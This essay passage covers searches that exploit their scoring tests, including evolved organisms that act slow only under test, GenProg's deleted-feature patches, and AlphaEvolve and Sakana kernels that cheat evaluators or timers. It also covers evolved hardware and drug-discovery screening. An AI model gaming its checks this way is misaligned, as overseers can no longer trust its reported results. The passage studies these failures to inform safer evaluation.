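Ofria wanted to study how organisms adapt to a high mutation rate, without the complication of their copying themselves ever faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, put the mutant in an isolated test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. The system eliminated mutants that copied themselves faster than their parents and kept the rest in the population.

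Copying rates should then have stopped improving. They held steady at first, but later began to rise. Ofria eventually discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and organisms had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs. They seemed dead in the test but copied faster than their parents in the main population.

The test eliminated every mutant that was fast in both environments, so the only fast mutants left to breed were those that happened to be slow in the test. The organisms didn't need to know they were being tested for this to happen. A filter like this selects for any difference in behavior that it fails to detect.

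Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs, drawn in the same way as those in the main population, so organisms could no longer tell the two apart. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Some organisms now randomly performed the tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test. Since the system tested organisms only when they mutated, one that passed could hand its advantage on to unmutated offspring without another test.

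Repeating the test would have made this harder but not impossible. An organism that performs the task half the time passes ten independent tests about once in a thousand attempts, but one that performs it 5% of the time passes all ten in about 60% of attempts. More testing would therefore have favored organisms that performed the tasks less often.

A realistic separate test was not enough, because the organisms' behavior varied by chance under identical conditions. Instead, Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

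### GenProg's patches re-examined

Anecdotes don't show how often such failures happen, but GenProg is a rare case where they have been counted. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in real software. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked the patches and found correct ones for only 2 of the 105, or about 2%. They also note that 36 of the "defects" were deliberate changes in functionality. Excluding those raises the share to 3% at most.

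The errors had two main sources. For 37 of the 55 supposedly fixed defects, none of the patches gave the right output even on the inputs used in the tests, some of which had checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. Of the 110 patches that did give the right output on the test inputs, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Removing a feature stops it from misbehaving, and the patch can still pass if the tests hardly use that feature. Some of the patches also introduced new security vulnerabilities.

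Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, to show how little GenProg's evolutionary search had contributed. Kali found correct patches for 3 defects, one more than GenProg. One likely reason the search contributed so little is that most of the defects made only a single test fail. A candidate either passed that test or did not, so selection could not favor candidates that had made partial progress.

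Qi and colleagues then gave GenProg stronger tests wherever it had produced an incorrect patch. The new tests ruled out the incorrect patches, but GenProg found no correct ones to replace them, probably in part because the changes it could make included few correct patches. This is still a large improvement for preventing accidents, because a tool that finds nothing is less dangerous than one that reports a false success.

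### Search guided by language models

Since 2025, the most prominent evolutionary searches have used language models to write the mutations. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) keeps a database of programs and their scores. It gives a language model some of the better programs and prompts it for a change that might improve them. An evaluator, a scoring program supplied by the user, runs the new version, and AlphaEvolve adds the result to the database.

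The language model's suggestions are much better informed than random changes, so AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of them, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions. The result doesn't necessarily take less search, though. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that themselves search, and each program could examine millions of candidates. The language model is also the product of a very large search.

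The method works very well where a computer can check answers exactly. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on 49 in 56 years. But even mathematical evaluators can have loopholes that the search exploits. Georgiev and colleagues, who tried the method on 67 problems, call this a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was that some conditions, such as a function never being negative, must hold at infinitely many points, and a program can check only some of them.

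Mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve see such exploits often. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 of them through more than 2,300 experiments. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." In one case, AlphaEvolve created a new type of list and redefined its "length". Another AI program screened each experiment for known loopholes before the experiment started. It caught many, but others emerged during the search.

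The best-known failure involved the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. The system evolves kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on graphics chips, and Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times. An outside user found that some of the kernels exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check (Import AI, 2025). Sakana admitted the exploit in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

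In Sakana's follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much the loopholes had inflated the measured speedups. They ran an improved system on 200 tasks from a standard benchmark and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Individual kernels had shown fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. Some real speedups remained, reaching up to 2.5 times on a new benchmark that tests each kernel under more varied conditions.

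These kernels were timed on real chips, in the environment where they would be used, but the timings could still be manipulated. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a later kernel benchmark, documents programs that moved work to a separate queue of operations that the timer did not cover, or delayed a calculation until the timing was over.

Similar failures continued through 2026. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search that evolved programs to decide which parts of a language model's working memory to keep. The evaluator did not check whether a program stayed within the memory limit, and the search exploited this. The researchers repaired the evaluator and later discarded another high-scoring program for reward hacking.

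*Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search over the software that surrounds a coding agent. One version wrote insecure code but still got a perfect score for both working code and security on the 30 tasks used in the search. The original had scored 46.7 out of 100 on the same tasks.

One partial defense is to limit what the search can change. According to *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), letting the language model rewrite whole files makes reward hacking more frequent and more subtle than restricting it to targeted edits. Another is to remove exploits before they can become parents. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the population. Its system has a second AI agent read each candidate and exclude suspected cheats. Ofria's experience suggests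 that the search will then favor exploits that the second agent misses.

### Why almost none of this hurt anyone

Most products of genetic algorithms never left the simulator. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* describes the usual experiment as a wheeled robot in an enclosure with only walls and a few objects needed for the task. The simulation contains nothing of value for the robot to damage. Researchers can let a low-scoring run finish, fix the problem and start again, losing only time and computing power.

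Products that exploit a simulator also tend to fail conspicuously outside it. A soft robot that depends on sinking into the floor will not move across a real floor. When researchers do transfer an evolved controller to a physical robot, they usually build an arena as bare as the simulated one, run the experiment once and supervise it closely. Some transfers succeed. Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved a wide range of walking styles in simulation, and a real six-legged robot then used them to find a workable gait within two minutes of being damaged. But conspicuous failure is reassuring only if it does little harm in the first real trial, and Feldt's brake would have failed with an aircraft attached.

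People also inspected many of the products before anyone relied on them. Google used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centers, scoring candidates in a simulator built from historical records. The winning rule was a formula a few lines long. Engineers tested it on recent data that the search had not used, and it could only rank machines that the existing system had already judged able to run the job. They then deployed it across all of Google's data centers, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise go to waste. Extensive search in simulation can therefore produce something safe enough for wide use if people can read the result and limit what it controls.

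Inspection is harder when the product is long or looks reasonable. AlphaEvolve's programs often run to thousands of lines, and Bäuerle and colleagues found that mathematicians mostly judged them by charts, pictures and the objects the programs constructed instead of reading the code. An earlier study tested how easy GenProg's patches were to maintain by having developers work with a sample of them, and the results favored the patches over human-written ones. Qi and colleagues later found no indication that any of the developers had noticed the patches were wrong.

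These protections come from how people have used evolved products, and they weaken when the products are put straight into use. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* gives the example of an evolved formula for judging loan applicants, which could be accurate on past data and still judge real borrowers by their race. The paper also discusses evolving robots in the physical world from the start, which avoids simulator errors but means every bad candidate acts on real surroundings.

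## Evolved hardware: experiments on physical circuits

In the 1990s, a few researchers began running genetic algorithms on real chips instead of in simulators. This ruled out failures like that of Feldt's brake, because the voltages were measured rather than simulated. The resulting circuits worked well on the chip and in the room where they had evolved, but many worked badly or not at all once someone moved them to another chip, changed the temperature or unplugged a nearby appliance.

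### Thompson's tone discriminator

The best-known experiment is Adrian Thompson's, from the mid-1990s. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the first circuit evolved directly on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose wiring and functions depend on a file of settings that a computer loads into it. Thompson's chip, the Xilinx XC6216, had a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each able to perform a simple logical operation on signals from its four neighbors. He used only a 10 × 10 corner, which took 1,800 bits to configure. No configuration could damage the chip, so the genetic algorithm could test any of them.

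The task was to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy for a circuit with a clock, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. The cells respond within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. Many people thought the task was impossible.

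To score a candidate, the computer loaded it onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output during each burst. The score was the difference between the average voltages for the two tones. Thompson had to scale the two averages differently, by less than 1%. Without this correction, a quirk of the measurement gave some credit to useless circuits that only connected the input to the output, and the search got stuck on them.

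Thompson had earlier scored only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 1 from a logical 0, and those experiments failed. The graded score worked because very small improvements raised it, whereas GenProg's patches usually got no credit for partial progress.

The search ran for 5,000 generations of 50 candidates each, or about 250,000 trials, more than 500 times as many as the biologists used for their nozzle. At five seconds each, the trials alone would take two weeks, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks.

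Thompson watched the best circuit's output on an oscilloscope, an instrument that displays a changing voltage:

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| First | A constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for the 1 kHz tone, still a copy of the 10 kHz tone |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady for the 1 kHz tone, still a copy of the 10 kHz tone |
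| 1,400 | Mostly high for the 1 kHz tone and mostly low for the 10 kHz tone, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for the 1 kHz tone and high for the 10 kHz tone, with rapid glitches in the latter |
| 3,500 | Correct except for occasional spikes |
| 4,100 | No visible faults |

The high and low outputs changed places during the search, which did not affect the score because it did not depend on the sign of the difference. Thompson thought the waveforms at generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". Engineers normally keep an FPGA's transistors either fully on or fully off so they can treat the cells as logic gates and ignore the underlying physics. The score did not require this, and the search produced a circuit that depended on the physics.

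### Cells that mattered without a connection

Thompson then tried to find out which of the 100 cells the final circuit used. He traced every path that could lead to the output, which ruled out about half the cells. Next, he fixed the outputs of more and more cells at a constant value, keeping each change only if the circuit still performed as well as before. He concluded that the circuit used only 32 cells to distinguish the tones.

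Some cells affected the circuit even though no chain of wires led from them to the output. Holding one of these cells, in the top left corner, at a constant value caused small faults, such as stray pulses or a short delay. Doing the same to another at the bottom right badly damaged performance, although its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells might influence their neighbors through the shared power supply or electromagnetic effects.

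Later probing explained part of this. The unconnected cells lie beside or along the paths of timing-critical signals, and they seem to alter the delays slightly. The timing mechanism remained unclear. The circuit appears completely inactive during each input pulse, yet it responds correctly to the pulse's length within 200 billionths of a second of the pulse ending. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, mention parasitic capacitance, the unintended storage of charge in a chip's structure, as a possible explanation.

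Some circuits behave normally for a long time and then suddenly change, even though nothing around them has changed. A five-second test would almost never reveal such a fault. Probing Thompson's circuit also showed that every high pulse of the input returns it to the same stable state, so it is very unlikely to drift into a bad one over weeks of use. People could establish this without fully understanding how the circuit worked.

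### Other temperatures and another part of the chip

During the search, the chip's temperature had varied by about five degrees either side of 31.2 °C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. Thompson then cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, and heated it to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb. It made errors at both temperatures. When cold, its output for the 1 kHz tone briefly jumped to 5 volts instead of staying low, and when hot, its output for the 10 kHz tone briefly dropped to zero. The circuit could measure time only by the natural speed of its components, which changes with temperature.

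The circuit did better with frequencies it had not been tested on. At its usual temperature, its output was a steady 5 volts for frequencies above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for those below 1.6 kHz. Working outside the test conditions in one respect therefore did not reliably show that it would work outside them in another.

Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, or roughly seven hours of testing, the search restored perfect performance. When he moved this new population back to the original region, the best circuit's score fell again, but another member worked perfectly.

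Thompson's score had almost perfect fidelity, since it measured what the circuit did on the task he cared about, but it had hardly any coverage. Every trial took place in one corner of one chip in one room, so a circuit that depended on the peculiarities of that corner scored as well as one that would work anywhere. More trials of the same kind could not have distinguished the two.

As a remedy, Thompson proposed running each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and powered at a range of voltages. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer. A configuration that works on half of all chips would work on ten randomly chosen ones only about once in a thousand times, though in a search with hundreds of thousands of candidates, some could still pass by luck. Thompson warned that the approach might not work, because no test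 could include every combination of conditions. He later built a controlled environment of this kind, which he called the Evolvatron. Thompson and Layzell returned to the problem in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000).

Evolved circuits were robust in some ways despite narrow testing. In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands describe an evolved circuit that used sonar to steer a real robot away from walls. It kept working even if any single bit of its memory was stuck at the wrong value. Thompson's other work suggests that mutation is the likely reason. Mutation changes bits at random in every generation, so a lineage that fails whenever one bit changes leaves fewer good descendants. The search therefore tests whether circuits tolerate damaged bits, without anyone planning it, but it has no comparable test for temperature.

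### Layzell's oscillators and the accidental radio

Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, built a board on which a computer could connect transistors in almost any pattern. In the main experiment that Bird and Layzell describe, the search could use ten transistors to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. The oscillator was meant to run at 25,000 cycles per second without the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the frequency.

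Scoring only the frequency and strength of oscillation did not work, because a random arrangement of transistors almost never oscillates. Layzell therefore gave credit for any output at all, even noise, to get the search started. For signals above 60 cycles per second, the score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, and k is a constant. The ratio f_min / f_max compares the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings and rewards a steady signal. Below 60 cycles per second, the score was just a. Layzell chose that cutoff so that circuits would get no credit for picking up the 50-cycle hum of the British mains.

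Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. These were the first oscillators evolved on physical hardware to reach their targets, but replacing their transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Layzell could not work out exactly how the circuits worked, and a simulation that included all the expected stray capacitance did not oscillate.

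Some of the other circuits also scored well without oscillating stably. When Layzell examined them with an oscilloscope, he found that they were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and the signals were steady enough over the two-millisecond sampling period to earn a good score. The precaution against mains hum had dealt with one source of stray signals but not this one. Layzell told Salon that he reacted with "a mixture of respect and humor" (*When machines breed*, 2004).

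Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because a programmer has to decide in advance which outside influences can reach a simulated circuit, and nobody would have thought to include the computers across the room.

Other circuits did the job they were scored on, but depended on other equipment in the laboratory. In earlier experiments, Layzell found circuits that used the oscilloscope attached to them as a path to ground (0 volts) and stopped working when he unplugged it. Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering. If the computer then reloaded them, setting the switches in the same order as before, they worked again whether or not the iron was plugged in.

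These cases call for different remedies. The radio scored well without doing what the score was meant to reward, so Layzell could have fixed the problem with a better scoring test, such as one that checked whether the signal continued inside a shielded box. The circuit that needed the oscilloscope would have passed any test of its output as long as the oscilloscope was attached. The experimenters had to change the circuit's surroundings to expose the problem, and they had no obvious reason to do that until they suspected it.

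Jason Lohn, who led NASA's work on evolved hardware at its Ames Research Center, told Salon about similar experiments in which researchers had accidentally powered a circuit through a faulty wire. Repairing the wire often disabled many of the most promising circuits. Because the defect was present in every trial, the search had selected circuits that depended on it.

### The Space Technology 5 antenna

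NASA's most successful evolved product, an antenna, came from a search that used no physical tests. The agency's Space Technology 5 mission used three satellites, each about half a meter across and weighing 25 kilograms, to measure how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetosphere. The satellites needed small antennas that would work over a wide range of angles. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved instructions for building each antenna, such as "add a wire of this length" or "turn by this angle", and scored the resulting designs in an electromagnetic simulator.

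The first evolved antenna had four identical arms. While it was being tested for flight, NASA changed the satellites' orbit, so the antennas now also had to work in directions closer to straight up, where the four-armed shape's symmetry left a dead spot. The team changed how designs were scored, restricted the search to a single arm, and ruled out branching wires, which had been hard to manufacture precisely. They had a new design and prototype within a month. The new antenna looked like a badly bent paper clip, a shape that NASA said most human designers would never have thought of.

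Tests in an echo-free chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center confirmed that the new antenna met the requirements. On a model of the spacecraft, efficiency was 38% with two conventional antennas, 80% with one conventional and one evolved, and 93% with two evolved. The evolved design took about three person-months of work, compared with five for the conventional one. The satellites were launched on March 22, 2006, carrying what Linden and colleagues call the first computer-evolved hardware in space. In *Space Technology 5*, Carlisle and Webb describe the three-month mission as a success.

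The search for the antenna design didn't need real-world feedback because simulators predict the behavior of a bent wire well. Its score also covered much more of the relevant conditions than Thompson's. It included the antenna's strength at five-degree steps over the required directions, at both the sending and receiving frequencies, with a penalty for every shortfall. It also penalized uneven strength around the antenna, because the satellites would be spinning at about 40 revolutions per minute. The engineers knew which conditions mattered in orbit and could easily include them.

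These results are a problem for the second premise of the argument that AI is a special case, which holds that rich real-world feedback makes opaque solutions work outside the laboratory. Thompson's circuit received such feedback in all of its roughly 250,000 trials and still depended on the part of the particular chip on which it evolved. The antenna received no real-world feedback until the search was over, yet it worked in space. The premise is more plausible if "rich" means that the feedback also covers the conditions of use.

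Nobody could have found Thompson's circuit in a simulator, since it relied on effects that simulators leave out, so the comparison does not favor simulation in general. The antenna also had physical tests before launch, and its designers had excluded shapes sensitive to small manufacturing errors. Each satellite carried two antennas, and NASA planned for only one to be evolved, which probably limited the damage a hidden fault could have done.

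### Why the field stayed small

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, blame the decline of experiments like Thompson's mainly on the loss of the chip he used, the Xilinx XC6216. Xilinx had published exactly what each bit of the chip's configuration file did, but it discontinued the chip soon after the early successes. For reasons of cost and security, manufacturers then stopped documenting their file formats and began encrypting the files, so researchers no longer knew which bits controlled what.

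Other researchers have blamed slow testing and poor scaling. Evolutionary methods that worked well on small circuits gave unsatisfactory results on larger ones, and two decades after the field began, they were still solving problems of about the same size as at the start. Whitley and colleagues regard such explanations as after-the-fact justifications, but their own experience supports the complaint about slow testing. Loading a candidate onto a modern chip took about 3.5 seconds, and they could not divide the work among several chips of the same model because the chips behaved differently.

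The circuits' dependence on particular chips was also a commercial problem, because a manufacturer needs a design that works on every copy of a chip. Whitley and colleagues acknowledge that this is why most evolutionary circuit design takes place in simulation. Some engineers also refused to use circuits they could not understand. Lohn told Salon that his group could not really help them "because a lot of times, we don't know what's in there".

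Whitley and colleagues revived the method on a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40, after outsiders had worked out its file format. In one experiment, they evolved a circuit to produce a set number of pulses per second. The best one earned the maximum score after about 75 generations, but its pulses were irregular, and its frequency was sometimes off by as much as 100 pulses per second. The score was based on the number of pulses in a single second, not on how evenly they were spaced.

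They then loaded this circuit onto three other chips of the same model. On two of them it produced no measurable output, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency. For comparison, they had loaded a simple hand-designed oscillator onto four chips, where its frequency varied by about 6%, from 9.37 to 9.91 million cycles per second. Ordinary variation between chips therefore stopped the evolved circuit from working properly but only slightly changed the frequency of the designed one.

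Temperature had a similar effect. When the researchers heated the original chip to 62 °C, the evolved circuit's frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output failed, and the circuit recovered once the chip had cooled. When they refrigerated the chip to 7 °C, the circuit produced no output for several minutes, until it had warmed up. Such obvious failures made evolved hardware less useful and gave it fewer opportunities to cause accidents.

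### Searching again on the spot

Dependence on one device does no harm if the evolved design is used only on that device. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, describe a system that used evolution to adjust filters for mobile phones. The manufactured components of each filter differ slightly from their specification, so the search finds settings that suit that filter. This allowed the use of cheaper parts and increased the share of filters good enough to sell.

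Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory applied the same idea to changing conditions. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes a circuit evolved at 27 °C to work as an AND gate, whose output is on only when both inputs are on. The circuit stopped working correctly as the temperature rose to 180 °C, and a new search at that temperature found a replacement. *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery* (Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues, 2004) reports restoring the function of circuits at up to 280 °C in the same way. A spacecraft could search for a new circuit whenever conditions changed, instead of being prepared for every temperature in advance.

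No one would have examined the new circuit before it went into service, and it would have been tested only under the conditions at the time. Gordon and Bentley report that Adrian Stoica and colleagues, who worked on such systems for NASA, considered this unacceptable for a spacecraft's critical controls because nobody could validate circuits evolved during operation. Stoica's team therefore concentrated on sensors, where a bad circuit would do less damage.

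## Drug discovery: screening, clinical trials and harm after approval

Nobody can predict everything a new molecule will do in a human body, so drug developers face the problem that worried Stoica's team on every project. They screen many molecules while testing is cheap and can't hurt anyone, then test the few that remain on people in stages.

### From a million compounds to one drug

Most projects begin with a target, usually a protein that seems to play a part in a disease. Robots then test a library of compounds for an effect on the target. A traditional library has 50,000 to 500,000 compounds, according to *Artificial intelligence and ultra-high performance computing methods and experiments for drug discovery*. Large companies can screen several million, but the quality of the results does not improve much. Virtual screening, in which a computer estimates whether a molecule would bind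 to the target, can cover many more. Szalay, in *AI in drug discovery*, gives figures of 10⁹ molecules for commercial platforms and 10¹⁵ or more for companies' private libraries. Even the private libraries hold only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁶⁰ molecules that might be usable as drugs.

Very few compounds have any effect on a given target. *An efficient computational chemistry approach to generating negative data* cites a screen in which only 51 of 284,220 compounds were active. Some apparent successes are artifacts of the test. In 2007, Feng and colleagues screened 70,563 compounds against an enzyme and found 1,274 that blocked it. When they added a little detergent, all but 70 of these stopped working or may have done so. The compounds had been clumping into particles that block almost any enzyme, which makes them useless as drugs. Like Layzell's accidental radio, they scored well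 without doing what the researchers wanted.

Chemists then spend years on lead optimization, in which they make variants of the best compounds and test them for strength, selectivity, absorption and toxicity. Researchers test the most promising ones in animals and then in people. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety and dose, Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in larger groups. Phase 4 studies follow approval.

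Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated what each stage involved between 2000 and 2018. The second column below follows from their success rates:

| Stage | Candidates entering per approved drug | Share that advance | Duration (months) | People per trial | Cost per candidate ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
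| Animal and other nonclinical tests | 11.8 | 68% | 31 | None | 11.8 |
| Phase 1 | 8.0 | 60% | 28 | 51 | 7.1 |
| Phase 2 | 4.8 | 36% | 34 | 235 | 21.0 |
| Phase 3 | 1.7 | 66% | 38 | 630 | 89.3 |
| Review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 1.1 | 88% | 16 | None | 2.6 |
| Phase 4 | 1.0 | Not applicable | 37 | 708 | 41 |

Some stages overlap, so the path from the first nonclinical tests to approval took just under ten years. It may now take longer, since IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) gives a median of ten years in 2025 for clinical development alone.

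Sertkaya and colleagues put the average cost of a successful drug at $172.7 million. Including failures raises it to $515.8 million, and also including the return investors could have earned elsewhere raises it to $879.3 million. Deloitte's *Measuring the return from pharmaceutical innovation* gives $2.67 billion for 2025, based on total research spending at 20 large companies, including failures.

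Drug discovery searches heavily among compounds, but gets faithful feedback only on the few tested in people. Choosing one compound from a million takes about 20 bits of selection, and choosing one from 10¹⁵ takes about 50. Reducing eight candidates to one in human trials takes only 3. Human trials therefore add little to the search, and are mostly used to reject bad candidates from the earlier stages.

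### Predictive validity

The early search is useful only if its scores predict what happens in people. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) uses a model much like the N-candidate model. The score is a test result, the true value is the eventual outcome in people, and the correlation between them, r, is the test's *predictive validity*. Developers advance the candidates whose results exceed a threshold, and they can set a higher threshold when they screen more compounds. The model gives the share of advanced candidates that would succeed in people.

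Suppose that one compound in 100 would succeed. The chance that an advanced candidate is one of them is then as follows:

| Predictive validity | Advance the best 1 in 10,000 | Best 1 in 100,000 | Best 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6% | 7% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 12% | 15% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 46% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 67% | 79% |

At 1 in 10,000, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the chance of success from 35% to 52%. Reaching 52% with a correlation of 0.5 would require screening about 40 times as many compounds. At a correlation of 0.2, even screening 100 times as many compounds helps less than raising the correlation to 0.3.

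Scannell and Bosley find that, over much of the range they examined, a change of 0.1 in the correlation matters more than a tenfold change in the number of compounds and can offset a hundredfold change. A tenfold increase in a machine's speed is easy to notice, but they suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider a 0.1 difference in the correlation too small to notice.

Several mediocre tests in sequence are a poor substitute for one good test. In one of the paper's examples, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 requires 14 candidates for every success, while two tests at 0.7 require 33 and three at 0.6 require 70. A second test can make decisions worse if it agrees closely with the first but only weakly with results in people. Researchers risk this when they validate a new laboratory test by checking it against an old one.

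The paper offers an explanation for the decline in drug research productivity. Between 1950 and 2010, the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold, even though the tools improved. During the 1980s and 1990s, for example, new methods increased the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that when an animal or laboratory model of a disease predicts human results well, researchers soon find good treatments and turn to other diseases. The diseases that remain uncured tend to have poor models, which researchers keep using because they have nothing better. A modest fall in the average correlation between model and human results could then cancel out a huge increase in screening. Scannell and Bosley also blame excessive enthusiasm for tests on isolated molecules. Researchers in the mid-twentieth century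 tried far fewer compounds, but they often tried them directly on patients.

The arithmetic is sound, but the historical explanation is still a hypothesis. Nobody knows the average correlation in 1950 or today, and measuring it properly would mean giving people many compounds that had failed earlier tests. New drugs also have to compete with the good ones already on the market, which reduces the return on research even if the tests are as good as ever. The hypothesis does fit the increase in drug approvals from about 2012, which Scannell and Bosley attribute to better models of rare diseases and of cancers with simple genetic causes.

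### More search and late-stage failure

The extra search has not produced a lasting fall in clinical failure rates. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, combined 25 publications covering 1963 to 2017. About 90% of the drugs that entered human trials in the 1960s failed to reach the market. The failure rate fell to 79.5% in the 1980s but rose to about 91% in the 2010s. About 77% of failures had biological causes, mainly that the drug did not work well enough or was unsafe.

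Several members of Filipova's team work for organizations that promote or develop alternatives to animal testing, and a critic, Groenen, has disputed that animal tests are to blame for the failures. In its reply, *Six decades of evidence*, the team denies that the original paper proposed a single cause. The failure rates don't depend on that dispute. They also don't rule out that methods of searching for drugs have improved, because developers may have been attempting to treat harder diseases or facing stricter regulators.

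Drugs designed with AI provide a more direct test, since AI can greatly extend the early search. Jayatunga and colleagues followed 75 compounds that companies specializing in AI had taken into human trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 compounds with Phase 1 results succeeded, as did 4 of the 10 with Phase 2 results. The Phase 1 success rate of 87% is well above the historical 40% to 65%, while the Phase 2 rate of 40% is typical. With only ten drugs, though, the true Phase 2 rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

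More recent data show a similar pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a 75% success rate in Phase 1 for AI-enabled drugs at smaller companies, and a Phase 2 rate similar to that of comparable drugs developed without AI. Too few AI-enabled drugs have reached Phase 3 to analyze. Industry-wide success rates did not change from the previous year.

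*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests that the phases differ because Phase 1 mainly tests whether the molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, which AI seems to be good at predicting, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients. A better molecule still fails if the target is wrong. The Phase 1 advantage may also come partly from the choice of projects. Bender and colleagues, whose argument appears in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, note that most AI-derived drugs address well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

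Results for individual drugs are mixed. Rentosertib is a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, and AI helped both to identify its target and to design the drug. *Redefining drug discovery* describes its Phase 2a trial, with 71 patients at 21 sites in China. After 12 weeks, the volume of air that patients on the highest dose could breathe out had risen by an average of 98 milliliters, compared with a fall of 20 milliliters on placebo. This is encouraging, but the trial was small and short, and it used lung volume as a proxy for survival.

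Other drugs have failed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that a Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 had limited efficacy. According to IntuitionLabs, Schrödinger stopped work on its computationally designed SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two deaths related to the treatment.

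AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on November 18, 2026, lists no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval. The closest is zasocitinib, which is due for an FDA decision in early 2027. Whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputed, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. There is therefore no good evidence yet that AI has changed late-stage failure rates, but there is also too little data to rule out a moderate improvement.

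### Faults that appeared in early trials

TGN1412 was an antibody that activated T cells, a type of immune cell. The German company TeGenero hoped it would treat leukemia and rheumatoid arthritis. On March 13, 2006, doctors at a trial unit in London gave it to six healthy men and gave two others a placebo. The dose was one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated without apparent harm. Within 90 minutes, all six men had a violent immune reaction, and within a day they were critically ill with several organs failing. They all survived, though one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

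The tests on monkeys had failed to predict the antibody's most important effect in people. Later research found that a type of T cell that reacts strongly to the antibody in people lacks the relevant receptor in these monkeys. Laboratory tests on human cells had also missed the danger, because the antibody has little effect on cells when it is dissolved in the liquid around them.

The trial's design also made the accident worse, because staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart, too soon to see how one man reacted before dosing the next. European regulators responded with guidance that developers should base the first dose of a high-risk drug on the smallest amount expected to have any effect in people, and should leave time between dosing the first volunteers.

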